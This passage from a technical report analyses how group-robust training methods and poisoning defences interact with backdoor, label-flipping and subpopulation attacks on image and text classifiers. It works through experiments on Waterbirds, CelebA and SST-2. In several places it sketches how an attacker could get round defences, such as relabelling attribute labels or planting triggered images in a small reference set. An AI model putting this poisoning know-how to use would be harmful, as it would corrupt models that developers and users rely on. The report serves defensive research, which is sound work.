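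For images, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a related approach called Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense, which is meant to keep the model from learning the link between trigger and label.

### When the same rule helps and when it harms

These defences had the opposite effect to Just Train Twice in the experiments where it strengthened a backdoor, although both kinds of method give more weight to examples that a weak first model gets wrong. The outcome depends on whether that model has already learned the trigger. If it has, the correction reduces the weight of the poisoned examples, but if it still misclassifies them, the correction increases it.

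The product-of-experts formula allows both outcomes. With β = 1, each example pushes the main model towards its label with a strength of 1 minus the combined probability of that label. While the main model is undecided between two classes, the combined probability equals b, so the push is 1 − b. Ordinary training would give every example a push of 0.5 at this point.

In a made-up example, a training set contains 1,000 film reviews. Ten are negative reviews that contain a trigger and are falsely labelled "positive". Another 20 belong to a minority group for which some natural shortcut fails. The small model gives the labels of these 20 a probability of 0.2 and the labels of the other 970 a probability of 0.8. It gives the false label of the poisoned reviews a probability of 0.98 if it has learned the trigger and 0.05 if it has not. The table shows each group's share of the total push.

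| Reviews | Ordinary training | Trigger learned | Trigger not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1.0% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| Minority group | 2.0% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| All others | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |

The minority group gains about as much in both cases, but the poison's share falls to a tenth of its original value in one and more than quadruples in the other. The harmful effect also lasts when the small model has not learned the trigger. Once the main model gives the false label a probability of 0.9, the push toward that label is still 0.68, compared with 0.1 under ordinary training.

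To justify the method, Liu, Wang and colleagues discuss texts whose trigger both models have learned and trigger-free texts about which the small model is undecided. They do not discuss the harmful case, in which the small model is confidently wrong about a poisoned label. The calculation describes only one moment in training, and the small model may learn the trigger later. Denoising could also weaken the effect, although the version that gives less weight to the small model's confident predictions would not affect these reviews.

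Just Train Twice raises the poison's share only if the first model misclassifies poisoned examples more often than the rest of the data. In the Waterbirds backdoor experiment, the first model misclassified about 47 of the 48 planted images and about 7.3% of the other images, so the poison's share rose. It would have fallen only if the model had misclassified at most three of the planted images.

The filter from He and colleagues also needs enough poisoned examples, for a different reason. If two labels are equally common, a trigger that appears in n texts, all with the same label, has a z-score of √n. For 48 texts, that is only 6.9, lower than the score of the ordinary word in the earlier example. But the filter gives no extra weight to the poisoned examples it misses, so if it fails, the attack stays roughly as strong as it was.

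*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) summarizes Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that isolates examples whose loss is low early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. This is nearly the reverse of Just Train Twice.

### Whether any experiment shows the switch

If this account is right, group-robust training should switch from amplifying a backdoor to protecting against it at some point as the poisoning rate rises. None of the experiments found for this report shows this switch.

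Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested poisoning rates only up to 2%, and within that range their attacks on Just Train Twice became more successful as the rate increased.

They also trained the first model for longer, which could have had the same effect as adding poison because the model had more time to learn the trigger. After 200 passes through the data, the backdoor still succeeded 29.5% of the time, about as often as when they forced the method to amplify all the poison (27.8%). If the first model had learned the trigger, the method would have copied none of the planted images, and the success rate should have been close to the 0.7% they measured without amplified poison.

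Most tests of shortcut-based defences start at higher poisoning rates. DPoE was tested at 5% and 20%, and at even higher rates in one experiment. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which describes a newer defence that uses a language model to generate likely triggers, reports rates from 10% to 40%.

He and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 1% with the sentence-structure attack and the word filter alone. On SST-2, reducing the rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of poisoned texts that the filter missed from 0.7% to 17.1%, and the attack's success rate from 20.8% to 38.2%. On QNLI, the filter missed only 0.4% of the poisoned texts at the 1% rate. Without a defence, the attack at 1% succeeded about 76% of the time on SST-2 and 87% on QNLI, so ordinary training learned even the weakest attack in this experiment well.

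The poisoning rates in the two lines of research overlap between 1% and 2%, but 1% is 48 images on Waterbirds and about 670 texts on SST-2. The studies also use different types of data, models and triggers. A proper test would apply one method to one dataset, increase the number of poisoned examples from a few dozen to several thousand, and record how many of them the first model misclassifies each time. It would also need ordinary training on the same data as a baseline.

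The switch probably would not depend on the poisoning rate alone, since an attacker can also make the poison slower to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes an attack that gives each poisoned image a trigger chosen at random from several types, so that each trigger appears in fewer images. The model learned these images more slowly than those from a standard single-trigger attack. The defence proposed in the same paper, which trains on a selected part of the data, still cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 2% or less.

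## Outliers, wrong labels and wrong group labels

Training data contains errors even when nobody attacks it. People mislabel photographs, record the wrong attribute, or collect examples that fit no class well. These examples tend to have high losses, so a group-robust method can mistake them for neglected examples, as it can with poisoned ones. Researchers have proposed several repairs for accidental errors. The experiments described below test these repairs without an attacker, so whether the repairs would stop one has to be judged from how they work.

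### Dropping the highest losses

CVaR DRO, which trains on the share α of examples with the highest loss, minimizes

CVaR_α(θ) = min over η: η + (1/α) · average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)

The best η is the cut-off that a share α of the losses exceeds, so the formula gives the average of the losses above it. On clean data, this guarantees without group labels that if every group makes up at least α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR_α. In the worst case, a group consists of exactly the share α of examples with the highest losses.

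Outliers with high losses claim the same weight. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, therefore proposed distributional and outlier robust optimization, which ignores a share ε of the examples before it looks for the hardest ones. It does so separately in each batch, the small set of n examples used for one update of the model:

1. Compute the n losses and sort them from highest to lowest.
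2. Ignore the highest m, where m is εn rounded down.
3. Compute CVaR_α on the other n − m losses and update the model to reduce it.

The ignored examples stay in the dataset and can count again in a later batch.

Suppose a batch of ten contains two poisoned examples with losses of 3.0 and 2.8, two minority examples with losses of 1.6 and 1.4, and six majority examples with losses of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The table uses α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2.

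| Method | Examples that count | Average loss | Poison's share of weight | Minority's share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All ten | 0.98 | 20% | 20% |
| CVaR | Five highest losses | 1.82 | 40% | 40% |
| CVaR with DORO | Third to sixth highest | 0.88 | 0% | 50% |

DORO works perfectly here because the two poisoned examples have the highest losses and ε matches their number. Small changes undo the benefit:

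- If the poisoned and minority examples trade losses, DORO discards both minority examples and gives the poison 50% of the weight, more than CVaR would.
- If ε is 0.1, DORO discards only one poisoned example. The other one alone gets 22% of the weight, more than the two together had under ordinary training.
- If the batch contains no poison and eight majority examples, DORO discards both minority examples, and the model learns only from the majority.

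Even a correct ε does not match the number of poisoned examples in every batch. If 1% of the training data is poisoned, a batch of 128 contains 1.28 poisoned examples on average, and an ε of 0.01 discards one example from every batch. About 28% of batches contain no poisoned example, so the rule discards a clean one. About 37% contain two or more, so at least one remains.

Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years, to show that outliers cause the trouble. It has 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups: white, other, male and female. CVaR and a related method, χ²-DRO, had lower accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss. They did this five times. On the remaining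 4,049 examples, both methods became accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought the problem back but hurt ordinary training only slightly.

The label-flipping step is the more convincing half of this experiment because the flipped labels are known to be errors. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss takes away the examples CVaR concentrates on, whether they are errors or just unusual people, so some improvement in stability was likely either way.

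On the full COMPAS data, DORO raised the worst-group accuracy of CVaR only from 68.2% to 69.1%. It helped more on CelebA, where Zhai and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups. Worst-group accuracy there was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with CVaR and DORO. The best ε on CelebA was 0.005, or about 814 images, which they take as a rough estimate of the dataset's natural share of outliers. The CelebA backdoor from the earlier experiments adds more than 1,600 images, so a developer who had tuned ε on clean data would leave at least half of the poison in place even if every discarded image were poisoned. Raising ε is risky because the 1,387 blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set, and DORO could discard them too. When Zhai and colleagues increased ε, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell.

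### A noisy group under Group DRO

Group DRO shifts weight between whole groups according to their losses, so one badly labelled group can end up with all the weight. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) ran a small test of this in *Focus on the Common Good*. Each example had two random features, and the correct label depended on whether their sum was positive. Two groups had 450 examples each and a third had 100. They flipped the labels of a random 20% of the training examples in one of the large groups.

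Piratla and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which cannot memorize false labels, so the loss of the noisy group stayed higher than that of the other groups. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group and gave no weight to the 100 clean minority examples it should have protected. They report the same trend for an 18-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits.

Their repair, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), prefers the group whose training step most reduces the average loss over all groups. Each group has a gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that group alone would change the model. CGD multiplies the weight of group i by

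exp(η · Σⱼ √(ℓᵢℓⱼ) · cos(gᵢ, gⱼ))

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here ℓᵢ is the group's loss, gᵢ its gradient and η a step size. The cosine is 1 if two groups pull the model in the same direction, 0 if they do not affect each other, and −1 if they pull in opposite directions. The sum includes the group itself, which contributes its own loss.

In the test with flipped labels, CGD did not concentrate on the noisy group. Its worst-group loss was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for Group DRO, and its learned classifier varied much less between runs.

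How well this would work against an attacker depends on the cosines between the groups' gradients. Suppose a corrupted group has a loss of 0.64, two clean groups each have a loss of 0.25, and the clean groups' gradients have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. If the corrupted group's cosine with both clean groups is −0.5, its sum is 0.24 and each clean group's is about 0.28, so weight moves to the clean groups. If that cosine is 0, the sums are 0.64 and about 0.48, and weight moves to the corrupted group. Piratla and colleagues note that CGD becomes Group DRO when the groups do not interact.

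A backdoor may come close to that second case, since a model can learn to respond to a white square without changing how it treats images that lack one. False labels without a trigger should conflict more with the clean groups, but CGD then lowers the weight of the whole group, so if 48 planted images share a group with the 56 genuine waterbirds on land, the genuine images lose weight too.

In another of Piratla and colleagues' tests, three groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples, and the best classifier for the middle group was a compromise between the best classifiers for the other two. Group DRO put half of the weight on one of the large groups and half on the smallest group, so each of the smallest group's two examples had a quarter of the total weight. CGD trained mostly on the middle group, and its worst-group loss was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for Group DRO. Anyone who could fill such a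 tiny group would have great influence over a model trained with Group DRO.

### Wrong group labels

An error in the second attribute, such as a land background recorded as water, leaves the class label correct but puts the example in the wrong group. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, worked out what this does to balancing. They consider two equally common classes and two minority groups, each with a share π of the data. If a share p of the attribute labels is wrong, the group that appears to be a minority has a share of

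(1 − p)π + p(½ − π)

The apparent minority group contains both real members and majority examples with a wrong attribute label. If each real minority group makes up π = 2% of the data and p = 5% of attribute labels are wrong, these two parts are 1.9% and 2.4% of the data, so most of the apparent minority group belongs to the majority. Balancing should raise each real minority group to 25% of the training weight, but here each reaches only about 11%, and only 7% when 10% of the labels are wrong.

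Stromberg and colleagues prove that the gain in worst-group accuracy from balancing, compared with ordinary training, shrinks steadily as p grows and disappears at 50%. Downsampling the large groups and upweighting the small ones give the same result. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear model with squared loss, and groups that differ only in their averages.

Their alternative, regularized annotation of domains (RAD), uses no attribute labels in the training data. It trains a linear classifier on a network's final representations, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's parameters to zero. The penalty is intended to keep only the strongest feature, which in biased data is usually the shortcut. RAD then treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as the minority and retrains the last layer with extra weight on them.

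The table compares worst-group accuracy at different rates of wrong attribute labels. RAD's figures do not change because it never uses these labels.

| Dataset and method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, downsampling | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| CelebA, upweighting | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI, downsampling | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
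| MultiNLI, upweighting | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| MultiNLI, RAD | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

Stromberg and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that RAD beats methods with group labels on several datasets when only 5% of the labels are wrong. At 5%, RAD beat both alternatives only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it was already ahead without noise. It overtook both at 10% on CelebA and MultiNLI, and at 15% on a coloured version of the handwritten digits. A developer with nearly perfect attribute labels therefore loses a few points by ignoring them.

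An attacker could do more damage than random noise with the same number of changes. On Waterbirds, relabeling 100 waterbirds on water as "on land" would enlarge the smallest group from 56 to 156 images, and the group's real members would fall from 25% to 9% of a balanced training set. The attacker would change about 2% of the attribute labels and no images or class labels. RAD is immune to this attack but still exposed to false class labels, because it selects examples that a first model gets wrong, as Just Train Twice does.

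### Wrong class labels

When class labels are wrong, improving the first model does not make these methods work. Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random. About 455 images from the two majority groups then have false labels, while the two minority groups together contain only 240 images. A first model that ignored the noise completely would still disagree with those 455 labels, so the error set would consist mostly of mislabelled majority images. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument against relying on noise-resistant losses.

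Just Train Twice makes false labels more harmful because it copies the examples that a first model misclassifies. If 30% of the labels are false and the first model misclassifies exactly those examples, making 50 copies of each leaves more than 95% of the second model's training data mislabelled, so the method teaches that model the opposite of the task.

One way to avoid this problem is to select examples without comparing predictions and labels. END, proposed by Oh and colleagues in 2022, selects examples on which a noise-resistant first model is uncertain. It does not select a landbird with a false label if the model is confident that the bird is a landbird. END then trains the whole network a second time.

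Stromberg and colleagues instead try to correct the labels before selecting examples. Their label-spreading method gives each example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in an existing network's representations. RAD or SELF, the last-layer method discussed earlier, then uses the corrected labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random and k is 11, six or more neighbours have false labels in only 1.2% of cases. Label spreading requires classes to form tight clusters in the representations. Stromberg and colleagues also assume that the existing network learned from clean data, but argue that this assumption can be relaxed because representations tend to withstand label noise.

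Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, replace loss with similarity to a trusted set of images. Their method, POTER, computes a weight for each training image before it trains the classifier, and then trains only once:

1. Take a network pretrained on a general image collection and record its representation of every image.
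2. Build a reference set from validation images of the minority groups, for example waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.
3. Within each class, spread a fixed total weight evenly over the training images and another equal total over the reference images. Find the cheapest way to move the first distribution onto the second, where the cost is the squared distance between representations.
4. For each training image, compute f, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image carried slightly more weight.
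5. Give each image a new weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are. Rescale them so that both classes have the same total, and cap the largest ones.

An image similar to the reference set has a low f and therefore a high weight. Ordinary training gives each image a weight of 1. On clean Waterbirds data, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. A landbird on land that is labeled "waterbird" should get a low weight, because POTER compares it with real waterbirds on land and the birds look different.

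The transport step matters because it limits how much weight each reference image can receive, so large groups of similar training images have to share that limit. When Jo and colleagues replaced this step with plain distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when a share of all training labels is flipped at random. Jo and colleagues took the figures for Just Train Twice and END from Oh and colleagues' paper. They ran the other methods themselves, though some of the noise-free results may come from earlier papers.

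| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Label spreading with RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Just Train Twice ends far below the 50% expected from guessing, as the calculation with copied false labels suggests. Group DRO also fails, although it had correct attribute labels. The noise hardly affects END, but END starts about 8 points below the best methods. The pattern on CelebA is similar. When 30% of the labels are wrong, POTER reaches 78.2% and END 77.8%, a gap well within the variation between runs.

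CivilComments is an exception. At 30% noise, POTER reached 63.1%, AFR 63.3% and label spreading 62.9%. Jo and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the dataset's main imbalance, which is between toxic and harmless comments, so that balancing the classes already provides much of the improvement.

### Noise confined to the minority groups

Errors are often concentrated in particular groups, and an attacker can concentrate them deliberately. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups. These groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy as the share of false labels within those groups rises.

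| Dataset and method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, label spreading with RAD | 88.1% | 72.6% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0% | 86.4% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| CelebA, label spreading with RAD | 79.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

When 60% of the labels in the affected groups are false, only about 144 of the 4,795 Waterbirds labels are wrong, or 3% of the dataset. Label spreading fails because it relies on the local majority. If an image's 11 nearest neighbours all belong to a group with 60% false labels, the majority vote is wrong about 75% of the time, so the correction adds errors. Gupta and colleagues use the same majority effect to explain subpopulation attacks.

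These false labels fit the shortcut, unlike the poison in the earlier attacks on Just Train Twice. If a landbird on water is labeled "waterbird", a first model that relies on the background will predict that label, so the method will not amplify the example. The damage comes mainly from hiding minority examples.

Random label noise across the whole dataset is closer to the subpopulation attack. At 10%, it mislabels about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds, while the attack introduces only about 96 such images at a 2% poisoning rate. POTER reaches 89.4% with 10% noise, so it is plausible that it would also withstand this attack.

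Confidence is less justified for backdoors and clean-label attacks, which Jo and colleagues did not test. The altered images of waterbirds on land in the targeted attack resemble the reference set, so POTER would probably give them about ten times their normal weight. An attacker can also estimate the weights in advance, because the pretrained network is public and ordinary photographs of waterbirds on land can stand in for the reference set.

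### The trusted data behind each repair

Every repair needs some data that the developer can trust. The table lists the trusted data each method used and how an attacker with access to that data could interfere. The last column is inferred from how each method works, since none of the studies tested such an attack.

| Repair | Trusted data | What an attacker could do with access |
|---|---|---|
| DORO | Validation set with group labels | Steer the choice of α, ε and the stopping point |
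| CGD | Group labels for all training examples | Move examples between groups to change their gradients |
| RAD | Clean validation set with group labels | Steer the choice of penalty and extra weight |
| Label spreading | The same as RAD, plus a network assumed to have learned from clean data | Steer these choices, or distort the representations so that neighbours mislead |
| END | Validation set with group labels | Steer the choice of settings |
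| POTER | Reference images and a validation set with group labels | Decide which training images gain weight |

DORO would lose its benefit without group labels on the validation set. When Zhai and colleagues chose CelebA models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, CVaR with DORO reached 72.2%. Choosing by average accuracy lowered this to 45.4%, about the same as the 45.8% for ordinary training with the same selection rule. Choosing by CVaR or by the DORO objective did even worse, at 39.8% and 41.3%. Zhai and colleagues call model selection without group labels an open question.

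RAD and label spreading split the original validation set in half. One half is used to train the last layer and may contain errors, but the other must be clean.

POTER depends on trusted data most directly, because the reference set determines the weights. On Waterbirds the set had 599 images, but worst-group accuracy was still 89.8% with only about 60 of them. Jo and colleagues also used the whole validation set without group labels and got 89.3%, though this set is unusually well balanced between backgrounds.

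Random errors in the reference labels did limited harm. With 30% of the labels flipped, about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" showed landbirds, and worst-group accuracy was 82.5%. An attacker would choose the errors more carefully. A reference set of 60 images contains only about 13 waterbirds on land, so 13 planted landbirds with a trigger would make up half of the waterbird reference. POTER would then give more weight to training images that resemble the planted ones, which could include poisoned images. However, a person can check 60 photographs in a few minutes, and such a small set is much easier to protect from an attacker than a training set of thousands.

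### What the guarantees cover

The theory behind DORO allows for deliberate corruption. Zhai and colleagues assume that a share 1 − ε of the training data comes from the clean distribution and the rest from any distribution, including one an attacker designs. If the square of the loss has a bounded average on clean data, the model that minimizes the DORO objective has a CVaR on clean data within a constant times √ε of the best possible value. This bound halves when the corrupted share falls to a quarter of its size.

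They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. To see why, suppose a developer must choose between two models. Model A has a loss of 0 on 95% of the training data and 4 on the other 5%, while model B has a loss of 1 everywhere. With α = 0.1, CVaR is the average loss on the worst tenth of the data, which is (0.05 × 4)/0.1 = 2 for A and 1 for B.

If the difficult 5% are real people, B is better by 1. If they are outliers, A has a loss of 0 on all clean data and is better by 1. The training data is the same in both cases, so any rule for choosing between A and B can pick the one that is worse by 1. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about natural features and planted triggers has the same structure.

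For the worst group, Zhai and colleagues' theorem says that its average loss is at most the larger of

3 × the DORO objective and (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε))

where α is the smallest group's share and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. On Waterbirds, α is 1.2%, so with 1% corruption the second term is about 26σ. But the limit on the squared loss already implies that no group with a share of α can have an average loss above σ/√α, which is about 9σ. The theorem therefore adds nothing here. It can improve on the simple limit only if ε is below roughly α/9, which corresponds to about six poisoned images on Waterbirds. The proofs also concern the exact minimum of the objective, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that training a neural network is not guaranteed to find it.

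The proofs for the other repairs are narrower. Piratla and colleagues prove that CGD reaches a point where small changes no longer reduce the average group loss, which includes the loss on any false labels. Jo and colleagues prove that their weighting formula solves the problem they set, but state that this does not guarantee the accuracy of a classifier trained with the weights.

Wasserstein DRO prepares a model for every distribution that could arise by moving the training examples a limited average distance. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) also allows for an attacker who replaces a share ε of the data arbitrarily. The paper bounds how far the resulting model can fall short of the best one and shows that this bound is essentially tight. Its practical algorithms rely on convex problems, which excludes the usual training of deep networks.

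*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Its error again grows in proportion to √ε. Such a model could serve as the last layer on top of a frozen network, but the guarantee would then cover only that layer. The guarantee also concerns robustness to small shifts in the data, not accuracy in the worst group.

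In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) design algorithms whose guarantee for each group weakens only with the amount of corruption inside that group, so false labels in one group cannot ruin predictions for another. In Dahme's attack on traffic recordings, such a guarantee would still protect the cars but would be much weaker for the trucks, about a quarter of which had false labels.

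## What poisoning defences do to minority groups

DORO ignores the examples with the highest losses so that they cannot dominate group-robust training. Many poisoning defences apply a similar rule to ordinary training and delete unusual examples, a practice called data sanitization. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) explains that poisoned examples have to differ from the rest of the training data to have an effect, so a defender can look for outliers. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes simple versions, such as removing examples that are far from the centre of their class or that a model trained on the full data fits badly. A waterbird on land could meet either criterion, in which case a sanitization defence would delete an example that Just Train Twice would make extra copies of.

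### How EPIc chooses what to drop

Most of the evidence on minority groups concerns Effective Poison Identification (EPIc), which Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022). It compares the examples' gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 passes through the data.
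2. Within each class, choose a set of medoids. These are real examples, picked so that every other example has a gradient close to that of at least one medoid. Their number is usually 10% to 30% of the dataset.
3. Assign every example to the nearest medoid in its class.
4. Drop each medoid to which no other example belongs.
5. Train on the remaining examples for a few passes, then return to step 2.

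Yang and colleagues designed EPIc mainly for clean-label attacks such as gradient matching, in which each poisoned image has a gradient close to that of a target image with the attacker's label. One such attack on CIFAR-10 needed only about 8% of its 500 poisoned images to succeed. The gradients of these images became isolated as they moved away from those of their own class and from one another.

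EPIc cut the success rate of gradient matching attacks on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 1%, while average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Yang and colleagues do not break down this drop in accuracy, so rare kinds of image could account for most of it. They also prove that training with EPIc stays close to training on all the data, but the proof concerns the loss over the whole training set, which can stay low while the loss on a small group rises.

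They stress that the effective poisoned images are not simply those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, dropping high-loss images removed more clean data and missed much of the poison. This advantage probably disappears on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have only two classes. To save computation, EPIc uses the gradient with respect to the input of the network's last layer, and with two classes this equals

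(1 − p) · (w_other − w_label)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the example's label, and the two w's are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The second factor is the same for all examples with the same label, so their gradients differ only in p. In this case, EPIc can distinguish between those examples only by their loss.

Suppose eleven images have the label "waterbird". Eight majority images have values of 1 − p between 0.01 and 0.05, two minority images have values of 0.40 and 0.65, and one poisoned image has a value of 0.95. With three medoids, EPIc picks a majority image and the images at 0.65 and 0.95. The image at 0.40 is closest to the one at 0.65, so EPIc keeps both minority images and drops only the poisoned one. With four medoids, the image at 0.40 also becomes a medoid, and EPIc drops both minority images and the poisoned one.

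### Worst-group accuracy with and without protection

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc on Waterbirds and on a random 10% of CelebA. It eventually removed nearly all the poisoned images, but it removed images from the smallest group at a similar rate. It removed a much smaller share of the majority groups, and the share for landbirds on water fell in between. Harder groups lost a larger share of their images, as the two-class formula would predict.

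The damage was measured by comparing EPIc with one version that never drops minority examples and another that drops them as early as possible. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| Dataset and attack | WGA, minority protected | WGA, standard EPIc | WGA, minority dropped early | Average accuracy, protected | Average accuracy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% ± 2.5 | 55.8% ± 6.0 | 50.7% ± 6.9 | 95.5% | 95.0% |
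| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% ± 3.0 | 55.3% ± 3.2 | 48.1% ± 7.3 | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, targeted | 50.2% ± 2.0 | 43.5% ± 7.8 | 44.3% ± 8.3 | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA (10%), backdoor | 54.8% ± 3.2 | 40.5% ± 4.5 | 34.8% ± 1.1 | 93.9% | 94.0% |

Average accuracy hardly reflects the harm. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, so a 14.3-point drop in their accuracy lowers the average by only about 0.13 points.

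Dropping minority examples also did not measurably improve security. The backdoor and subpopulation attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in all three versions, and the targeted attack succeeded 13.3% of the time in each. However, a developer would need group labels to protect the minority in this way.

The Waterbirds differences all point in the same direction, but they are small compared with the variation between runs. For the backdoor, the gap between the protected and standard versions was 3.6 points at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and only 0.3 points at 2%. The gap on CelebA is much clearer, but it shrinks as the training set grows:

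| Share of CelebA used | WGA, minority protected | WGA, standard EPIc | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 14.3 points |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 3.9 points |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 2.3 points |

On the full dataset, the gap is well within the variation between runs, although Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call it persistent. It closes mainly because the protected version gets worse with more data, an odd result that they do not explain.

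The experiments also did not include an undefended model trained on the same poisoned data. In the paper's separate subpopulation experiment on the full CelebA dataset, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy between 41.1% and 47.2%, so the 43.6% with EPIc is not unusual. The protected version is not a neutral baseline either, because it drops some majority images and keeps every minority image, which raises the minority's share of the training data. The experiments therefore show that EPIc would do better if it knew the groups, at least on small samples of CelebA, but not that using EPIc is worse for minority groups than using no defence.

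Other defences may have similar side effects. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* evaluates several defences and proposes a metric for harm to particular subpopulations.

### Defences in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train copies of one model on their own data and send only their parameter changes to a central server. The server never sees the examples, so it cannot filter them. If it simply averages the changes, a single malicious client can have a large influence. Three defences limit that influence:

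- **Coordinate median** takes the median of the clients' changes for each parameter.
- **Trimmed mean** discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- **SparseFed** applies only the largest changes in each round, in this experiment to fewer than 5% of the parameters.

Suppose ten clients propose changes to one parameter. Nine have no minority examples and propose −0.05, while the tenth has many and proposes +1.0. The average is +0.055, but the median is −0.05, so the tenth client has no influence if the server uses the median. The server cannot distinguish an attacker from a client with unusual but genuine data.

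Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table shows how many percentage points each defence lost compared with plain averaging. Minority examples were spread across all clients except in the last row, where only 10% of the clients had any.

| Defence | Fall in WGA | Fall in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate median | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
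| Trimmed mean | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed without momentum | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed with momentum | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed with momentum, minority on few clients | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The coordinate median gives the clearest result, because worst-group accuracy fell by almost 24 points while average accuracy rose slightly. Even when clients receive random shares of the data, many can have no examples from a small group. If 100 clients received random shares of the Waterbirds training set, more than half would have no waterbirds on land.

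The trimmed mean result is harder to interpret. Trimmed mean did almost twice as much damage as the median, even though it discarded only two values at each end, while taking the median of ten values amounts to discarding four. Discarding outlying changes was therefore probably not the only cause of the harm, and the large fall in average accuracy suggests that training went badly in general. The SparseFed results vary too much to give a good estimate of the size of its effect. Its loss in average accuracy, 11.0 ± 17.7, could come from two nearly normal runs and one that largely failed.

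The results also omit attack success rates, so they do not show how much security was gained in exchange for the lost accuracy. Fair federated objectives take the opposite approach and give more weight to clients with high losses.

### Checking inputs after training

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use and leaves the training data unchanged. It perturbs each input and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model is uncertain. If a trigger controls the prediction, the model should stay confident despite the perturbations, so low entropy suggests a trigger.

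Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues applied STRIP to a Waterbirds model they had trained with Just Train Twice on backdoored data. No entropy threshold caught the triggered images without also flagging clean ones. They blame the strong regularization that group-robust training needs, which makes the model less confident about all inputs. They penalized large parameter values 10,000 times as strongly for Just Train Twice as in the EPIc experiments.

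The weakness of the backdoor may also have contributed. The trigger worked on only about 20% of test images in this setting, so most triggered images produced no confident false prediction for STRIP to detect. The CelebA model, whose trigger worked 97.7% of the time, would have been a better test. In any case, this experiment shows a problem with using STRIP on group-robust models, not a specific harm to minority groups.

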